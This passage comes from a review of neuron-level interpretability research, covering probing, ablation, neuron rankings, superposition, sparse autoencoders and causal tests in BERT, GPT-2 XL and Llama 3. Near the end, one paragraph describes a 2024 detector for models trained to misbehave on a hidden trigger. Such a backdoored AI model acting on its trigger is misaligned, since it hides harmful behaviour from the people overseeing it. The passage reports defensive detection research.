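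Zeroing neurons generally worked badly. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. Once they had zeroed 600 to 700, BERT mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. Zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes gave better results than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

They therefore compared the rankings by shifting, and increased the number of neurons until the score stopped rising. The table gives the score at that point, with the number of neurons in brackets. LINEAR is their version of LCA:

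| Property | Layer | LINEAR | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
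| | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

LINEAR beat the Gaussian ranking in eight of the nine cases, although probes using small sets of neurons had been more accurate with the Gaussian ranking. Antverg and Belinkov took this reversal as evidence that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses. The result counts against judging rankings by probe accuracy, but it is fairly favorable to LCA. Shifting the neurons at the bottom of any of the rankings had no effect on BERT's output, so LCA places neurons that BERT uses above ones that it doesn't.

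Probeless beat LINEAR in five of the nine cases and needed fewer neurons in all but one, where they tied. Antverg and Belinkov called Probeless the most effective ranking for interventions but noted that it also caused more unrelated errors.

The comparison gives Probeless an advantage. With two labels, such as singular and plural, Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activations for each label, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to this difference. Probeless therefore selects exactly the neurons that the intervention moves furthest. This resembles the first pitfall, in which a ranking does well because the test shares its criterion. This advantage may also have helped LINEAR against the Gaussian ranking, since LINEAR's top neurons overlap most with those of Probeless.

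Dalvi's group accepted the general point. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues write that researchers have rarely explored whether a model uses the knowledge it encodes, and that most studies leave causation out of both the method and its evaluation. They count Bau and colleagues among the exceptions. Their table comparing methods has a column for whether an interpretation is connected to the model's predictions, and the entry is "no" for both LCA and Probeless.

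### Why zeroing can mislead

If zeroing a neuron has no effect, the model may not use the information in it, or other neurons may hold the same information. The group's work suggests that the second explanation is often plausible. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues grouped BERT's neurons by how strongly their activations correlated over about 44,000 words. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained new classifiers on these for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis. They could drop 85% of the neurons in BERT, and 92% in XLNet, a similar model, without lowering average accuracy.

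Most groups of near-duplicates contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones. The study's results with fewer neurons come from newly trained classifiers, which can learn to use whatever neurons remain. BERT's own later layers have fixed weights and may depend on neurons that a classifier can do without, so the study doesn't show that BERT could still predict words with 15% of its neurons.

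*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why redundancy makes ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose a model stores the answer to a yes-or-no question in two coordinates, as (1, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no, and a probe reads only the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no. The old probe can no longer tell them apart, but a new probe can read the answer from the second coordinate without loss.

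Ablating the first coordinate makes the model fail if its later layers read that coordinate, even though the second still holds the answer. If they read the second instead, the model performs as before. A large drop in performance therefore shows only that the model relied on the ablated copy, not that it needed the information. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still need the information, because the ablation didn't remove it.

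Jiang tested this on small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity). After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, one transformer lost close to a third of its task accuracy when the direction was removed, although the new probe was as accurate as the old one.

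Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. Two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, had lost little or no accuracy on parity when Jiang removed a single direction. When Jiang removed up to 256 directions, Pythia lost 71% of its advantage over guessing and Mamba lost 89%. On a task where guessing gives 50%, a 71% loss would take a perfect model from 100% to 64.5%. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced the models' advantage by less than 3%.

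These averages come from four training runs per model and vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The removal was also incomplete, as new probes still scored 54% on Pythia and 64% on Mamba. On the bracket task, the contrast was weaker for Pythia, which lost 0.92 after removal of the probes' directions and 0.42 after removal of random ones. One run of a smaller Mamba model had the opposite result on parity. After Jiang removed 23 directions, no linear probe could find the answer, yet the model lost nothing. This is the study's clearest case of a model encoding information in a layer without needing it there, at least in linear form.

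Jiang removed directions that combine many neurons, and did not test single neurons or LCA's rankings. The same reasoning applies to neuron ablation, because zeroing a neuron is the same as removing a direction with all its weight on that neuron. If zeroing LCA's top noun neurons barely affected translation, the system might still rely on information about nouns in other neurons. The group's 2018 retraining tests make this likely, since even the lowest-ranked neurons recovered most of the probe's accuracy.

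This doesn't show that LCA ranks neurons badly, and it affects the shifting experiments less. If shifting 50 neurons changes a word's gender while any other copies of the information stay unchanged, the model's output must depend on those 50. A failed shift is harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues' 21% success rate for gender could mean that they chose the wrong neurons, or that other copies outweighed the ones they changed.

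A successful shift can also mislead. Jiang cites Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that an intervention can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, while acting through a normally dormant pathway. This is a particular concern when an intervention sets a neuron to −20 or moves it by eight times the usual difference between two labels.

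## Are single neurons the right unit? The work and later mechanistic interpretability

Dalvi's group and its critics disagree about how to rank neurons, but their rankings are all based on the assumption that individual neurons are worth ranking. A network may instead store a property as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons, and use the same neurons for other properties too. This view is now common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

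### Three features in two neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Dalvi's group knew of such neurons. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ji Xin and colleagues that found both polysemantic neurons and neurons devoted to a single concept. One possible explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties such as whether a word is a number) than it has neurons.

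Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It could use these activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Month name | 1.0 | 0 |
| Number | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Negation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three patterns, plotted on a plane, point in directions 120 degrees apart. To detect a number, a later layer can multiply the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and add the results. The sum is about 1 for a number and −0.5 for a month or a negation, so the later layer can ignore any sum below zero. This works only if the features rarely occur together. If all three were present, their activations would add up to zero and the later layer would detect none of them.

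A linear probe works well on this arrangement. If the three labels are equally common and the probe has only an L2 penalty, its weights for each label are proportional to that label's row in the table. LCA ranks neurons by absolute weight, so it produces the same list for numbers and negations, with neuron 2 first and neuron 1 second. Adding LCA's L1 penalty would change the weights, but the two lists would still match.

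These lists are correct, since zeroing neuron 2 would make numbers and negations indistinguishable. But they omit the only difference between the two patterns, which is the sign of neuron 2's activation. The probe's weights contain the direction for each feature, but LCA loses it by ignoring signs when it ranks neurons.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If two neurons represent one feature as (0.7, 0.7) and another as (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats superposition in large language models as unproven, partly because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Ranking neurons is equally difficult with or without superposition, because the features don't line up with single neurons.

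### The case for neurons

Neurons are the model's own units, so researchers don't have to train another network to obtain them. Selecting neurons can also save computation. Sajjad and colleagues report that, for several tasks, the group's work on redundancy reduced the input to new classifiers to less than 10% of the neurons while keeping over 97% of the performance. On tasks that label each word in a sentence, this made computation up to 6.2 times faster. Using a direction that combines all 768 neurons of a BERT layer doesn't save computation in this way, because the model still has to compute all of them.

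Neurons are a more natural unit of analysis in some parts of a transformer than in others. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which applies a nonlinear function to each of its inner neurons separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. This makes features more likely to align with those neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts them with the vector passed from layer to layer, where no such function acts on each position separately and a feature may lie along any direction.

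This distinction favours the group's 2018 experiments over its later ones, because an LSTM also applies nonlinear functions to each position separately. In BERT, by contrast, the group mostly analysed the 768 outputs of each layer, which make up the vector passed between layers. Training might still align some features with these neurons, but the architecture does little to encourage this.

Dalvi's group never assumed that every property has its own neuron, and chose the elastic net partly to find groups of neurons that represent a property together. But Sajjad and colleagues concede that the elastic net's effectiveness with groups "has not been empirically validated". They also note that testing every combination of neurons is computationally intractable. A single BERT layer has more than two trillion possible sets of five neurons.

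Fan and colleagues concede that none of the methods they compared explicitly identifies neurons in superposition. They argue that, in theory, only the elastic net can find both neurons with one function and neurons with several, and that Probeless can't find neurons with several. They offer no experiment to support this, and the example above counts against it. Probeless would also rank neuron 2 first for both numbers and negations. The elastic net's grouping effect wouldn't help, because the L2 penalty groups neurons that duplicate each other, and the activations of the two neurons are uncorrelated. Superposition can combine neurons that behave quite differently.

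### Looking for concepts without labels

A probe can only find properties that someone has labelled in advance. Sajjad and colleagues warn that a model may learn categories that don't match human ones, which would make the analysis incomplete or incorrect. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi and colleagues therefore grouped BERT's word vectors without using labels, and people then annotated the resulting groups of words.

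Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, including Dalvi, automated the annotation in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022). They collected vectors for 25,000 distinct words in ten contexts each. In each layer, their algorithm started with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merged clusters until 1,000 were left, keeping the variation within them as small as possible. They compared these clusters with human-defined categories such as parts of speech, suffixes and word meanings, and counted a match when the two agreed by at least 90%.

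In the standard version of BERT, 47.2% of the clusters matched a human category. Across seven models, the figure ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a multilingual model whose clusters often just grouped words that shared a sequence of letters. Lower layers mostly captured spelling and word endings, while grammatical categories were clearer in the middle and higher layers.

A cluster that is 85% nouns counts as unmatched, so the half of BERT's concepts that went unmatched are not all unknown to linguists. The method also puts each vector in exactly one cluster, so it can't represent a word as having several features at once. "Alps" might be grouped with other plurals or with other places, but not with both. Like probing, clustering shows what the vectors encode but not what the model uses. Sajjad and colleagues describe clustering and probing as complementary.

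### Sparse autoencoders

Other researchers also wanted to find features without labels, but looked for directions instead of clusters. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, often four to eight times as long, and its decoder $D$ tries to reconstruct $h$ from that list. Training minimises

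$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, as in LCA, but on the feature activations instead of a probe's weights, so only a few features are active for any given word. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would learn three directions, one for each row of the table. People or language models then name each feature from the text that activates it most.

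According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of these features are much more specific than neurons, and changing some of them affects the model's behaviour. But often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Some features also fail to activate on words they should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Researchers can detect these failures by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept.

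Probes also remain competitive when labels are available. The review cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which probing beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. The review recommends supervised methods such as probes for concepts chosen in advance, and autoencoders for exploration. Sparse autoencoders address the limitation that led Dalvi's group to clustering, but they are a poor replacement for a probe when the goal is to find where a model encodes nouns.

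### Testing written explanations of neurons

Work on single neurons also continued. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and comparing the predictions with the real activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. They first tested whether each neuron activated on the text its explanation described, and only on that text. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the examples that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for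 "Thursday" in another.

They also trained linear probes to predict whether a text fitted an explanation, using either neurons with similar explanations or random neurons from a layer. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error into one number, with 1 as the best result:

| Neurons given to the probe | Similar explanations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
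| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With one neuron, selection doubles the score, but with 16 it adds only 0.04, much as in the earlier tests of neuron rankings.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL used its neurons as GPT-4's explanations implied. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen using the explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen using explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than those chosen by a simple baseline, which looked for high activations on the relevant words and low activations on others.

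That baseline resembles Probeless, so its success supports the idea that comparing activations between labels can find neurons a model uses. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. However, Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causal effects.

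### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) returned to the Dalvi group's original subject in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They looked for neurons that help determine whether the next word will be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The neurons they studied are inside the feed-forward blocks, where the architectural case for treating single neurons as the unit of analysis is stronger than it is for BERT's layer outputs.

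They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the prediction instead of by probe weights. Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effects on the model's prediction. They kept neurons that were often influential for a part of speech, then used a statistical test to remove those that were about equally common across all four. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. They disabled all of these at once and checked how often the next word changed its part of speech:

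| Original part of speech | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |

The average is 41.2% for the selected neurons and 3.6% for the random ones. This is direct evidence that Llama 3 relies on the selected neurons, and it includes the random comparison that the 2018 ablations for LCA lacked. It is weaker evidence that the neurons specialise in grammar, because disabling any highly influential neurons could change the next word and often its part of speech. A stricter control would disable equally influential neurons that show no preference for a part of speech.

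Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next word's part of speech based on which of these neurons were most influential. It reached 91% accuracy using 97 neurons in the last layer. But they had measured each neuron's influence on the model's prediction of that same word, so the classifier's inputs depended on the answer.

Another approach is to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Gao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with most of their weights, in some cases more than 99%, set to zero. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and more neurons respond to a single concept. The models perform worse for their size and need much more computing power to train, and the method is hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

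### What later researchers kept

Linear probes are still standard, and researchers still rank neurons, but they now often use the probe's whole direction instead of its largest weights. One simple method resembles Probeless, though the resemblance doesn't show that Probeless influenced it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues subtracted a model's mean activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Instead of ranking neurons by this difference, as Probeless does, they used the full difference to detect when a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger was about to do so. The detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly.

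Citations are mixed evidence of the group's influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Dalvi and colleagues with extending probing to identify neurons automatically, and describes later work that builds on their latent concepts. But Sajjad is one of the review's five senior advisers, so its credit is not independent. Saki Norouzi and colleagues cite the group's 2020 study of BERT as earlier evidence of linguistic neurons, but take their selection method from other work. Huang and colleagues cite none of the group's main neuron papers, and take the distinction between encoded and used information from Antverg and Belinkov.

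The review's standards for probing are closer to the critics' position than to the group's early practice. They include control tasks, simple probes, repeated runs with different random seeds, and causal tests of whether the model uses what the probe finds. The review's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes probing without causal tests, though the review recommends probes for generating hypotheses.
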